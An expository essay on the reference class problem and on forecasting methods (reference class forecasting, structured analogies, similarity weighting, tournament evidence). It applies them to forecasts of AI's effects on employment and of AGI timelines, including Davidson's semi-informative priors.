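Most cases have no neat answer. Franklin repeats an old puzzle about whether Jones, a Texan philosopher, is a millionaire in an imaginary world where 99 percent of Texans are millionaires but only 1 percent of philosophers are. Reichenbach would have made no forecast without data on Texan philosophers. Franklin calls the problem unsolved and thinks any way of combining such conflicting figures is unreliable.

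### Is the problem only about frequencies?

The frequency interpretation defines a probability as a frequency within a class, so it faces the reference class problem. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations of probability face it as well.

The classical interpretation defines probability as the share of equally likely possibilities in which an event happens, so the answer depends on how a forecaster divides up the possibilities. The logical interpretation defines it as how strongly the evidence supports a claim, so the answer depends on what the forecaster includes as evidence. The propensity interpretation defines it as the tendency of a type of situation to produce an outcome, so the forecaster has to decide which type the situation belongs to.

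The subjective interpretation treats probabilities as degrees of belief. Some versions avoid the reference class problem by letting a person simply believe something to degree 0.3, but it is then unclear why that number should guide anyone's decisions. Hájek calls these versions "no-theory" theories. Versions that require beliefs to match known frequencies still face the problem, because the believer has to choose which frequency to use.

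Hájek proposes treating all probabilities as conditional. John Smith then has one probability of dying given that he is English and another given that he lives in India, and the two don't contradict each other. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which one to use in practice, and an insurer still has to charge Smith a single price.

In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Thorn replies that people who think the problem rules out objective answers usually only describe it, and that Hájek's scepticism relies on peculiarities of Reichenbach's theory. Thorn also shows that some classes are plainly illegitimate. To predict whether a dachshund named Flint will live to twelve, a forecaster could use the class of Flint plus every dachshund that died younger. The class is narrow and the statistics are excellent, but whoever built it chose the other members by their outcomes.

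This reply is correct but incomplete. Rules against rigged reference classes exclude some classes but often leave more than one to choose from. For example, they would have allowed the choices of both of Maxwell's forecasters.

Roth and Tolbert offer a more practical reply for people who make many forecasts. Suppose one model predicts that 30 percent of a group of 1,000 patients will return to hospital, and another predicts 70 percent. Whatever the actual rate, at least one model will be wrong by 20 points or more. The hospital can correct that model, find the next group for which the two predictions differ, and repeat the process. In one of Roth and Tolbert's examples, about 34,000 cases are enough to bring two models within five percentage points of each other for 95 percent of people.

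The method does not work for a single prediction. It could help forecast which workers will lose their jobs, because there are millions of workers, but not whether AI will transform the whole economy, which is one event. Most of the dispute over reference classes for AI has been about that second question.

### Hanson's growth jumps and Yudkowsky's objection

The economist Robin Hanson forecasts the effect of machine intelligence from the history of economic growth. Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 2* summarises his argument. The growth rate of the world economy rose about 250-fold with farming and about 60-fold with industry. The industrial economy has now doubled about as many times as the farming economy did before industry replaced it, so another jump could come this century.

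If the economy now doubles every 20 years, a 60-fold jump would make it double every four months, and a 250-fold jump about once a month. Hanson drew on three past jumps and projected a doubling every week or two. With so few cases, each modelling choice has a large effect. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson had used growth since 10,000 BC to suggest a shift to much faster growth in roughly 150 years.

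History also may not contain separate jumps to count. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, starting from the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100 and 40. These figures look more like one accelerating curve than a sudden industrial jump. But the doubling time reached 15 years in 1975 and has since risen to more than 20, so a forecaster who extended the curve would have overestimated growth for half a century. Hanson's version, in which growth steadies between jumps, fits recent decades better.

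*The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses an imaginary dialogue with Plato to object to the method itself. Plato argues that waking follows sleep and sleep follows waking, so life must follow death. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns down and never relights. Both have taken an outside view, and neither can show the other which similarity matters.

Yudkowsky argues that the outside view works for tasks such as writing textbooks because people have done them many times, with similar delays. He expects it to be less accurate the more a new case's causes differ from those of past cases. Two people who argue about causes can at least test their claims. Engineers landed a spacecraft on the Moon without a base rate for Moon landings, because they understood the parts.

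When Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2010, he called the exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis". By then there were at least three reference classes for advanced AI.

| Class | Past cases | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps in economic growth (Hanson) | Farming and industry | The economy doubles within weeks or months |
| Beliefs in the coming of a new world (a LessWrong user called taw) | Failed prophecies | Nothing of the kind happens |
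| Changes in what produces complex designs (Yudkowsky) | The origins of life and of human intelligence | A break larger than anything in economic history |

Yudkowsky offered the third class mostly to show how easy it is to find a reference class, and preferred to make weak, vague predictions by reasoning about causes. The second class has the most members, but its success rate of zero depends on who compiles the list. Anyone who predicted in 1800 that steam would create a new world was right, and including that prediction would raise the rate.

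Yudkowsky's claim that accuracy falls with causal distance is plausible, but he offered it as an expectation, without data. His character Plato also rightly replies that a poor estimate can still be the best one available. Unfamiliar causes make the inside view less accurate too, so the choice depends on which method loses accuracy faster. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay *The Weak Inside View* points out that people who bet on computers improving faster or slower than their long-run trend did badly, while those who followed the trend did well. Hinton's forecast about radiologists, which he based on what the software could do, is a similar warning against relying on the inside view. Engineers understand rockets far better than anyone understands AI or labour markets, so the Moon landing gives little support to inside views of either.

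Yudkowsky also complained that people say "outside view" to end an argument, as if considering the details could only make a forecast worse. Hanson replied that this was unfair to him because he had discussed the details for years. He also thought that the inside and outside views differ only in degree, and that the real issue is how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are. Yudkowsky's complaint is fair against forecasters who stop at the base rate, but not against Kahneman, who used it only as a starting point.

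### Would it help to drop the term?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that people stop saying "outside view" because they use it for too many different methods, including counting past cases, extending a trend, drawing an analogy and deferring to experts. Psychologists have good evidence that people finish projects late and should consult their own record. That evidence doesn't support an analogy between AI and the Industrial Revolution, but calling both "the outside view" makes it seem to. Saying "reference class" instead prompts readers to ask which class the forecaster chose and why.

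Yudkowsky predicted that people would start calling their analogies "reference class forecasting". That seems likely, but a false claim to have a reference class is easier to expose, because one can ask for the membership rule, the list of members and the number of times the outcome occurred. Hanson could provide all three, though his list is very short.

### When is a class too remote?

By Yudkowsky's test, if the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from each other, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy. One forecaster objected that this is a matter of degree, since even next year is not a random draw from the past ten years. The test is still useful, but its result depends on which differences the forecaster measures. AI differs from cash machines and dial telephones in far more ways than they differ from each other, but many of those differences may not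 affect employment.

A better test is to leave out one member of the class, predict it from the others and measure the error. Hanson's class does poorly, because someone who expected industry to match farming's 250-fold jump would have been wrong by a factor of about four. A forecaster has little reason to trust a class on a doubtful case if it gives poor predictions for cases that clearly belong to it.

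Forecasters can improve a reference class by splitting it on a feature that sets the new case apart. The philosopher Wesley Salmon said that a proper reference class should be homogeneous, meaning that no further division changes the frequency of the outcome. Suppose occupations shrank in 30 percent of cases when a machine did one of their tasks and in 80 percent when it did most of them. A forecaster who expects AI to do most of an occupation's tasks should use the 80 percent figure instead of the combined one.

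This test doesn't work for the most important difference, which is that AI may also learn a displaced worker's next job. Hardly any past case apart from the horse has that feature, so forecasters can't split the class and compare. They have to reason about causes instead, because a lack of data is not evidence that the difference doesn't matter.

### Does it help to use several classes?

David Manheim, who has competed successfully in forecasting tournaments, argues that choosing a reference class always depends on a model of how the world works. To estimate how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live, a demographer would look up 37-year-old men in North Korea, where male life expectancy is 68. Someone interested in heredity would note that his father lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82. A political scientist would study dictators, then dictators of small countries. Eventually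 they would narrow the class to those with nuclear weapons who had seen what happened to Libya's Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme, which leaves only Kim.

Manheim therefore recommends consulting several models and the classes that go with them. The simplest way to combine them is to average their forecasts, which helps if their errors differ. For example, if four classes each give an estimate with a typical error of 20 points, and the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 10 points.

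But if all four are also 15 points too low for the same reason, averaging them only reduces the typical error from 25 points to 18, and adding more classes with the same bias can't bring it below 15. Classes of past technologies probably share a bias, because displaced workers could usually move to other work.

Weighting all classes equally also lets a forecaster change the average by splitting one class into several. If one class gives a probability of 80 percent and the class of failed prophecies gives zero, the average is 40 percent. Dividing the prophecies into five classes, one for each century, lowers the average to 13 percent without adding any information.

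Averaging the rates from two good reference classes can give a bad forecast. Suppose an outcome occurs in 10 percent of all cases, but in 40 percent of those with one warning sign and 60 percent of those with another. Averaging the two rates gives 50 percent for a case with both signs. If the signs are independent pieces of evidence, the first multiplies the odds by 6 and the second by 13.5, which raises them from 1:9 to 9:1, or 90 percent. The right answer lies outside the range of the two classes because each class leaves out the evidence from the other sign. Thorn suggests that when two overlapping classes give 40 and 60 percent, and nothing else is known, a probability between them is reasonable. That condition doesn't hold here, because the forecaster also knows that both rates are far above the overall rate of 10 percent.

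Manheim reaches a similar conclusion in the discussion under his essay, where he says that a simple average of models usually beats a single model but does worse than working out what can be learned from each one. His best example is Tesla's share price, which stood at $1,800 in 2020 after spending 90 percent of the previous year between $200 and $1,000, so neither the company's own recent past nor other car makers provided a useful reference class. Manheim instead used the prices of options, contracts whose value depends on how far traders expect a share to move, and says that on such questions he easily beat forecasters who built models from past prices.

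No options market shows how many customer service agents will have jobs in 2035, but forecasters can still ask what each reference class is evidence of before they average across classes. The history of telephone operators is evidence of what happens to workers after a machine takes their jobs, and chess ratings are evidence of how fast machines improve. A forecast of employment needs both kinds of evidence, which aren't competing estimates of the same quantity.

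## Which formal methods turn past cases into forecasts, and how accurate are they?

Three published methods turn past cases into a forecast, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give each case. Reference class forecasting counts every case in the class equally. Structured analogies, as its inventors tested it, uses only the case that an expert rates as most similar. Similarity-based forecasting uses every case but gives more weight to the more similar ones.

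Each method has been more accurate than a common alternative in at least one test. But the tests covered subjects such as road budgets, pay disputes and film revenues, which have clear outcomes within a few years. Anyone using these methods for AI needs to know why they worked in those tests.

### Reference class forecasting

In Kahneman's story about the textbook, Seymour Fox said that 60 percent of similar teams finished, in seven to ten years, which is enough to forecast both whether and when a team would finish. If the finishing times were spread evenly across that range, half of all teams had finished after nine and a half years, so a team needed to allow that long for an even chance of meeting its deadline. No deadline would have given a team an 80 percent chance, because only 60 percent ever finished.

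The project's prospects were slightly worse because the expert rated the team slightly below average in resources and potential, according to Kahneman and Lovallo's account, which the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces. The team quietly ignored the forecast and continued the project. Conversable Economist quotes a 2023 interview in which Kahneman said he "idiotically" didn't act on the forecast.

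Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure that the British government adopted for transport projects in 2004. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new project.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in the class, such as the percentage by which each project's final cost exceeded its estimate.
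3. Place the new project in that distribution, and add enough to its budget to bring the risk of an overrun down to an acceptable level.

The addition is called an uplift. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of past projects whose costs overran by *x* or less. If the funder will accept a probability *q* of going over budget, the uplift *u* is the value for which

*F*(*u*) = 1 − *q*

and the budget is the original estimate multiplied by 1 + *u*.

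Flyvbjerg's reference class for roads had 172 projects, and 80 percent of them had cost overruns of 32 percent or less. A planner who estimates that a motorway will cost £100 million and accepts a 20 percent risk of overrun therefore needs a budget of £132 million. The budget falls to £115 million at a 50 percent risk and rises to £145 million at a 10 percent risk. Each percentage point of risk removed adds about £0.6 million to the budget between 50 and 20 percent, and £1.3 million between 20 and 10 percent.

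Planners need uplifts because their errors mostly go in one direction. Costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 20 percent for roads, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 45 percent for railways, and forecasts did not improve in 70 years. Flyvbjerg argues that poor data and models would produce errors that average about zero and shrink over time. He instead blames optimism and "strategic misrepresentation", in which planners deliberately understate costs to get their projects approved. Honest planners whose forecasts are right on average could also produce this pattern. If governments tend to approve whichever projects look cheapest, the approved ones will include too many underestimates.

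The first recorded use of the uplifts was for a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoter estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25 percent, for contingencies and optimism. The engineering firm Ove Arup applied the rail uplifts instead and found that a budget of £357 million had a 50 percent chance of being enough, and a budget of £400 million had an 80 percent chance. By those figures, the line would probably cost more than the promoter's total of £319 million.

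That verdict depended on a class of only 46 railways. In 2020 the consultancy Oxford Global Projects used much more data to recalculate the uplifts for the British government in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*.

| Type of project | Past projects, 2004 | Past projects, 2020 | Uplift for a 50% risk, 2004 | Uplift for a 50% risk, 2020 | Uplift for a 20% risk, 2004 | Uplift for a 20% risk, 2020 |
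|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 977 | 15% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Railways | 46 | 355 | 40% | 19% | 57% | 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 117 | 23% | 20% | 55% | 62% |

The uplift that gives a rail project an even chance of staying within budget fell by half. With the newer figure, the Edinburgh line would have needed only £303 million, so the promoter's budget would have looked adequate. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the change, because the average overrun was 45 percent in the first class, with a standard error of about 6 points, and 30 percent in the larger class. Leaving out the most extreme projects lowered the second average somewhat, but the first 46 railways were probably also unrepresentative. Even in a field with good records, the choice of reference class can change whether a budget looks adequate.

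Oxford Global Projects considers fewer than 20 projects too few for a reference class, and recommends using international data when there are fewer British projects than that. It had only six British bridges and tunnels, with a median overrun of 51 percent, compared with 20 percent for the whole class. It combined them with the rest of the class partly because a test found no significant difference, but a test on six projects could easily miss a large difference. Few people could list even 20 well-documented cases of a machine taking over most of an occupation's work.

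The same data show why a forecaster should report the whole distribution. Half of 5,303 information technology projects cost no more than planned, yet the average overrun was 42 percent because some projects had very large overruns. AI could likewise change most occupations little and cause a few to collapse. The median effect would then be a poor guide to how much help displaced workers will need.

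### Has it made budgets more accurate?

The largest before-and-after comparison, *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park 2021), found that large British transport projects approved after the government adopted the method had average cost overruns of 5 percent, compared with 38 percent for earlier projects. The method may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups contain different kinds of projects. The earlier figure comes from a different study of 50 large public projects, some of which were not transport projects. Of Park's 39 later projects, 35 were roads, which had smaller overruns to begin with.

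Flyvbjerg's figures allow a fairer comparison. Suppose that planners went on underestimating the cost of roads by as much as before, so that the final cost was 1.204 times their estimate, and simply added the 15 percent uplift. The average overrun against the new budget would be

1.204 / 1.15 − 1 = 0.047

or 4.7 percent. Park's British roads overran by 4.66 percent. The match is partly luck, since costs varied a great deal, but it suggests that the method did what its designers intended. Past overruns predicted later ones, and the uplift corrected for most of them. The projects themselves did not necessarily become any cheaper.

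Park also compared the British projects with 68 in the United States, where planners used Monte Carlo simulation. This method estimates the range of possible costs by drawing many random combinations of risks. American planners aimed to keep 70 percent of projects within budget but achieved only 53 percent. British planners aimed for 50 percent and achieved 62 percent. Chance could explain the British difference, but the American shortfall is too large for that.

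The errors in the British forecasts varied more, however, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, compared with 27 for the American projects. They ranged from 58 percent too high to 176 percent too low. An uplift raises every budget in a class by the same proportion, so it can correct the average without identifying which projects will go wrong. Similarly, someone forecasting employment from a reference class might correctly estimate that a third of exposed occupations will shrink without knowing which ones.

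Other tests mostly favour the method. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) found in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* that it predicted cost and time better than the most common traditional methods, including Monte Carlo simulation. Oxford Global Projects reviews studies of a hydropower dam, 420 Turkish buildings and two small samples of wind farms, and reports better forecasts in each. It concludes that the method outperforms others only when the class is large enough and the new project resembles the projects in it. The consultancy maintains the database behind the British uplifts, so it has a stake in the results. However, Themsen argues in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* that the method made estimates for very large public projects less accurate.

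One criticism of the uplift is that planners who know about it can lower their estimates to offset it. A planner who thinks that only a £100 million road will win approval can submit an estimate of £87 million, which a 15 percent uplift brings back to £100 million. Park's results give little sign that this happened on British roads, because the uplift would then have failed to reduce overruns. Another criticism is that contractors will spend a larger budget simply because it is there. Flyvbjerg accepts this risk and recommends strict contracts and cost control. Neither problem affects employment forecasts in the same way, though companies that sell AI and unions that oppose it both have reasons to bias their estimates.

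Cancelled projects are a bigger problem for anyone who borrows the method. They have no final cost, so they drop out of the distribution, and they are also missing from Park's data. Fox's answer was useful because it included the teams that gave up. A reference class for technology should include machines that inventors expected to replace workers but that never worked well enough to sell. Historians write much less about these machines, and leaving them out would make automation look more certain than it was.

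Flyvbjerg also concedes that reference class forecasting can miss outcomes that have no precedent, and that choosing a class is harder for unfamiliar technologies. The method works best for projects that are new to their planners but familiar elsewhere, such as a city's first tram. AI is new to everyone, but some of its effects, such as a fall in the price of a service, have precedents.

Kahneman and Tversky's original proposal leaves more room for the details of a case. Instead of replacing an expert's guess with the class average, the forecaster moves the guess towards it:

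forecast = class average + ρ × (guess − class average)

The number ρ is the correlation between guesses and outcomes in similar past cases, assuming that the two vary by about the same amount. Suppose exposed occupations lost 10 percent of their jobs on average, and an expert predicts that customer service will lose 50 percent. If the correlation is 0.3, the forecast is 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 22 percent. The forecast would be 10 percent if such guesses had been worthless and 50 percent if they had been perfect. Much of the dispute over AI is about ρ, because people who trust their understanding of the technology are in effect claiming that ρ is high.

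### Structured analogies

Forecasters often have too few cases for a distribution, or outcomes that they can't put on a single scale. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong designed a method for such situations. They suspected that people who reason from analogies usually find one that supports the forecast they already had in mind, and then stop looking. Their method has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the target and lists its possible outcomes.
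2. The administrator recruits experts, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many similar past cases as possible.
4. The experts list similarities and differences, rate each case's similarity to the target from 0 to 10, and match its outcome to one on the administrator's list.
5. The administrator derives the forecast by a rule chosen in advance, such as taking the outcome of the highest-rated case.

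One expert, for example, had to forecast how a hostile bid for a telephone company would end. The expert rated three past cases for similarity, giving a bank takeover an 8, a merger of government agencies a 4, and a merger of two facilities a 3. The bank takeover matched the outcome in which the bid succeeds at about the offered price, so that outcome became the forecast.

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested the structured analogies method on eight real conflicts. Experts picked the right outcome 32 percent of the time with unaided judgment and 46 percent of the time with the method. Their 2004 working version gives the results for each conflict. In that version, they disguised conflicts that had already taken place and dropped the answers of anyone who recognised one.

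| Conflict | Guessing at random | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Athletes' pay demand | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee's grievance | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Investment in a new technology | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| New way of selling appliances | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Dispute over a dam | 33% | 50% | 92% |
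| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% |

The method did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but two of them, the athletes and the dam, account for most of the gain. In the other six, the average improvement was about five percentage points. Eight conflicts are too few to show which of these results is typical.

In Green and Armstrong's study, experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 percent of the time. That figure comes from only 23 forecasts, so its standard error is about 10 percentage points. People with five or more years as conflict specialists did slightly worse than those with less experience. Knowing a relevant case well seems to matter more than working in the field for a long time.

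The comparison also wasn't a randomised experiment. Forty-four of the 106 "unaided" forecasts came from experts who were given the instructions for structured analogies but couldn't think of any. If experts who can think of analogies also know more about the subject, they might have been more accurate than the others even without the method. But those 44 forecasts were slightly more accurate than the other unaided ones, which gives some reason to doubt this explanation.

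The best evidence for the rule in step 5 comes from experts who overruled it. After listing their analogies, the experts also made their own forecasts, and 22 of these contradicted the outcome of the analogies. Those forecasts were right 25 percent of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 percent of the time. So it may be worth holding forecasters to the past cases they call most similar, at least when they know those cases well.

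Asking the experts to discuss the problem with other people did not improve accuracy. Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of pooling all 210 analogies, some of which gave more weight to the more similar cases. Each was right about 40 percent of the time, which was worse than relying on each expert's closest case.

Green also tested simulated interaction, in which people act out the roles of the parties and the result of their negotiation becomes the forecast. Students playing the roles produced the right outcome 62 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for structured analogies in the same work and about a third for unaided experts and game theorists. This matches the best group of experts in the earlier comparison but requires no experts. Role play suits conflicts because their outcomes depend on how a few parties respond to each other. It might help to forecast a strike over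 AI or a negotiation between two governments, but it can't reproduce the decisions of millions of employers and customers.

An administrator could try structured analogies on employment by asking labour historians whether, by 2035, the number of customer service agents will rise, fall by less than a quarter, or fall by a quarter or more. But most of the historians might think of the same cases. If five experts all name bank tellers, the administrator has five ratings of one case. The experts would also rate similarity by their own judgment, and the hawk and eagle stories showed that people readily retrieve cases that look alike but work differently. Asking them to list differences as well as similarities may reduce this problem, but Green and Armstrong did not test that step separately.

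### Similarity-based forecasting

In the 2023 interview, Kahneman asked which class a director's new film belongs to, that director's earlier films or other films of the same genre. He said there was no single answer. Similarity-based forecasting avoids part of the problem by using both groups and giving each film a weight. If past case *i* had outcome *yᵢ* and its similarity to the new case is *sᵢ*, the forecast is the weighted average

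*ŷ* = Σ *sᵢyᵢ* / Σ *sᵢ*

Suppose three past films earned $100 million, $40 million and $20 million, and their similarities to a new film are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Weighting earnings by similarity gives a forecast of (80 + 20 + 4) / 1.5, or about $69 million. Equal weights, as in a reference class, would give about $53 million. Using only the most similar film, as Green and Armstrong's rule does, would give $100 million. All three methods are weighted averages that differ only in their weights.

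The idea comes from case-based decision theory, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed for decisions in which nobody can list everything that might happen. Bleichrodt, Filko and colleagues (2017), in *Making Case-Based Decision Theory Directly Observable*, explain that a person in this theory chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

*U*(*a*) = Σ *s* × *u*(*r*)

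where *r* is the result of each remembered case, *u*(*r*) is how good that result was, and *s* is how similar the case is to taking action *a* now. This is a sum, while a forecast needs an average. Ten remembered cases with a similarity of 0.5 and a value of 2 add up to 10, which beats a single perfect match with a value of 8. That may describe how people choose, but a film shouldn't have a higher revenue forecast just because more films resemble it.

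Determining the weights is harder. According to Bleichrodt and colleagues, existing tests either asked people to judge similarity or assumed a mathematical form for it. They propose inferring the weights from choices instead. Suppose someone choosing between two property investments leans towards one of them, but would be indifferent if past investment A had earned €2,000 more, or if past investment B had earned €6,000 more. A then counts three times as much as B in the decision.

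Their two experiments confirmed the theory's predictions with one exception. In one test, the relative weight of two cases changed when participants learned of a further case, although the formula assumes it doesn't. The same may well happen with AI, since reading about horses may change how similar someone thinks tellers and accountants are. The experiments also measured only which cases influence people, not whether those cases are a good guide to the outcome.

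There is little evidence on accuracy. In two tests by Lovallo and colleagues, using more cases improved forecasts for private-equity investments, and weighting cases by similarity improved forecasts of film revenues. In an older test described by Green and Armstrong, a related technique forecast sales promotions for two products no more accurately than an expert buyer did. Green and Armstrong's own weighted schemes for forecasting conflicts did worse than using the single closest case. Weighting probably works better for films because there are thousands of them, with revenues on a single scale.

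Weighting also has a cost, because it reduces the amount of data. If the cases are about equally variable, the precision of a weighted average is that of an ordinary average of

*n* = (Σ *sᵢ*)² / Σ *sᵢ*²

cases. For twenty past technologies, two with a similarity of 1 and the rest with 0.1, this works out at 6.6. The forecaster has lost two-thirds of the sample in exchange for a closer match. That is worthwhile if the similar cases really do have more similar outcomes, which a forecaster can check by predicting each past case from the others. If they don't, equal weights would be better.

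People who rate how closely past cases resemble AI also usually know the outcomes. Someone who expects mass unemployment can give horses a high rating and bank tellers a low one without noticing the bias. Film studios can reduce this problem by having people rate descriptions of films with the revenues removed, but removing the outcome from a description of horses would do little, because few people who know the case could forget what happened.

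### The evidence from forecasting tournaments

None of these studies tests whether ordinary forecasters do better when they look for comparable cases. The best evidence on that comes from tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Between 2011 and 2015, the Good Judgment Project, a university team, asked volunteers to estimate probabilities for more than a hundred questions a year, such as whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date.

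The project randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probabilistic reasoning. The training took less than an hour and covered how to find comparison classes and base rates, average independent estimates, update on new evidence and watch for common biases. Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than untrained ones in all four years, by 10, 12, 6 and 7 percent.

These gains are real but modest. For an event that happens, a forecast of 60 percent has a squared error of 0.16, and raising the forecast to 62 percent lowers that error by about 10 percent, to 0.144. Still, the training took only an hour, and its benefit lasted through tournaments of about nine months.

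The training was assigned randomly, so it is the most likely cause of the difference. However, the analysis counted only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year, which could bias the comparison if training affected who stayed. A more serious limitation is that the experiment tested a package of advice. In the first year, another randomly chosen group learned to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, with no lesson on reference classes. This group improved by 11 percent, slightly more than the group that learned about base rates. The experiment therefore shows that a short course in careful thinking improves forecasts, but it doesn't show that reference classes cause the improvement.

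The evidence that comparison classes themselves improve accuracy is correlational. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used. Forecasts were more accurate when people ticked the box for comparison classes, and less accurate when they ticked the one for post-mortems. People write post-mortems after getting something wrong, so the bad forecast probably led to the post-mortem. Comparison classes may not have caused the better forecasts either, since people may use base rates mainly on questions where good ones exist, and those questions may be easier.

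Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, studied what forecasters wrote rather than which boxes they ticked. One 2019 question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored, and another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues trained a program to recognise the second kind of reasoning, largely from words such as "year", "last", "average" and "highest".

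Karvetski and colleagues analysed 485 of the 537 forecasters in the 2019 tournament, leaving out those with fewer than ten usable forecasts. People whose explanations used more comparison classes were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.32 in the Good Judgment Project's data. Comparison classes could therefore account for about 3 percent and 10 percent of the differences in accuracy (the squares of the correlations). In the year that had both measures, the program's ratings predicted accuracy better than the boxes forecasters ticked, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.15, which suggests that people are not very good at reporting how they reasoned.

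Part of the correlation between comparison classes and accuracy may reflect effort. Longer explanations scored much higher for comparison classes, and people who wrote more were also more accurate. Karvetski and colleagues found that comparison classes predicted accuracy significantly better than length did, so effort probably isn't the whole explanation. But their second dataset mixed ordinary volunteers with trained forecasters, teams and "superforecasters" (people selected for past accuracy). Skilled people may use comparison classes and also do many other things well. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a lesson on comparison classes or an equally long lesson without them.

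The tournament questions also differ greatly from forecasts of AI and employment. They lasted from a few weeks to about a year, and only 15 of the 399 questions in 2019 concerned technology. Many were about events such as elections and price changes, for which past cases are easy to find. The tournaments are therefore good evidence that using base rates is a sensible habit, but weaker evidence that it helps when the reference class has five members and the outcome won't be known for ten years.

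### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | At least 20 comparable cases with outcomes on one scale, including failures | A full distribution, from which the forecaster can read the risk of any outcome | The class is small or unrepresentative, the new case has no precedent, or the question is which member of the class will do badly |
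| Structured analogies | At least five experts who each know two or more relevant cases, preferably at first hand, and a short list of possible outcomes | The single most likely outcome, without a probability unless the administrator combines several experts | The experts all think of the same famous case, or rate similarity by appearance |
| Similarity-based forecasting | Many cases with outcomes on one scale, and similarity ratings by people who don't know the outcomes | A weighted average, and a distribution if the forecaster applies the weights to every outcome | Similarity has little to do with the outcome, or a few cases carry nearly all the weight |

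## How have forecasts based on reference classes done on AI?

Forecasters have used reference classes to estimate when AI will match people at almost everything and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. These long-range estimates vary enormously with the choice of class, and nobody can score them yet. Most forecasts that looked only a year or two ahead underestimated AI progress. Reliance on base rates explains some of those errors, but forecasters who reasoned from causes often made the same mistake.

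### Estimating a date from years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person at no greater cost. He deliberately ignored how capable AI already was and asked what someone should believe if they knew only how long researchers had been trying, how much effort they had made, and that they had not succeeded.

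A rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures and no successes. If each year since AI research began in 1956 counts as an attempt, 64 failed years imply a 20 percent chance of AGI within the next 16. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent in the first ten, which nobody should have believed.

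Davidson therefore replaces the 50 percent with a much lower first-year chance, *p*. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (1/*p* + *n*)

If *p* is 1/300 and researchers have failed for 65 years, from 1956 to 2020, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/365. The chance of failure is 364/365 in 2021, 365/366 in 2022, and so on. Most terms cancel when the sixteen fractions for 2021 through 2036 are multiplied, leaving 364/380, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/380, or 4.2 percent.

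A first-year chance of 1/300 implies even odds, as of 1956, that AGI would arrive within 299 years. Someone who expected that would hardly be surprised by 65 years of failure, which lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/365. The result therefore depends mostly on *p*, which Davidson chooses using four reference classes. The last column here gives the formula's result for each.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
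|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 to 1/50 | 0.5% to 12% |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 8.9% |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.6% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson considers ambitious technologies the most informative class. He lists eleven examples, with a median completion time of 75 years, but all of them succeeded, so he chose a lower *p* of 1/300 to allow for failures. The mathematical conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. The same conflict between good statistics and relevance arises with narrow reference classes.

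The starting date matters less. One could start counting in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, or in 1650, when philosophers began to describe reasoning as a system of symbols. These dates give 4.8 and 2.3 percent with *p* at 1/300, and 12 and 3.3 percent with *p* at 1/100. One could also start in 5000 BC, because people have always tried to save themselves work, and get 0.2 percent, but that would count a year in the Bronze Age as heavily as a recent one. If each year counts in proportion to its technological progress, the period before 1956 is worth about 140 modern years, which gives 3.1 percent.

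The estimate rises when Davidson measures research effort instead of years, counting each 1 percent increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI. He assumes that AI research grows by 11 percent a year and a typical field by 4.3 percent, so a year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many of these increases as a year in a typical field. The 65 failed years then count as 161 and the next 16 as 40, which gives 40/500, or 8 percent. Counting increases in the computing power used to train the largest system gives about 15 percent, because that computing power has grown even faster than research effort.

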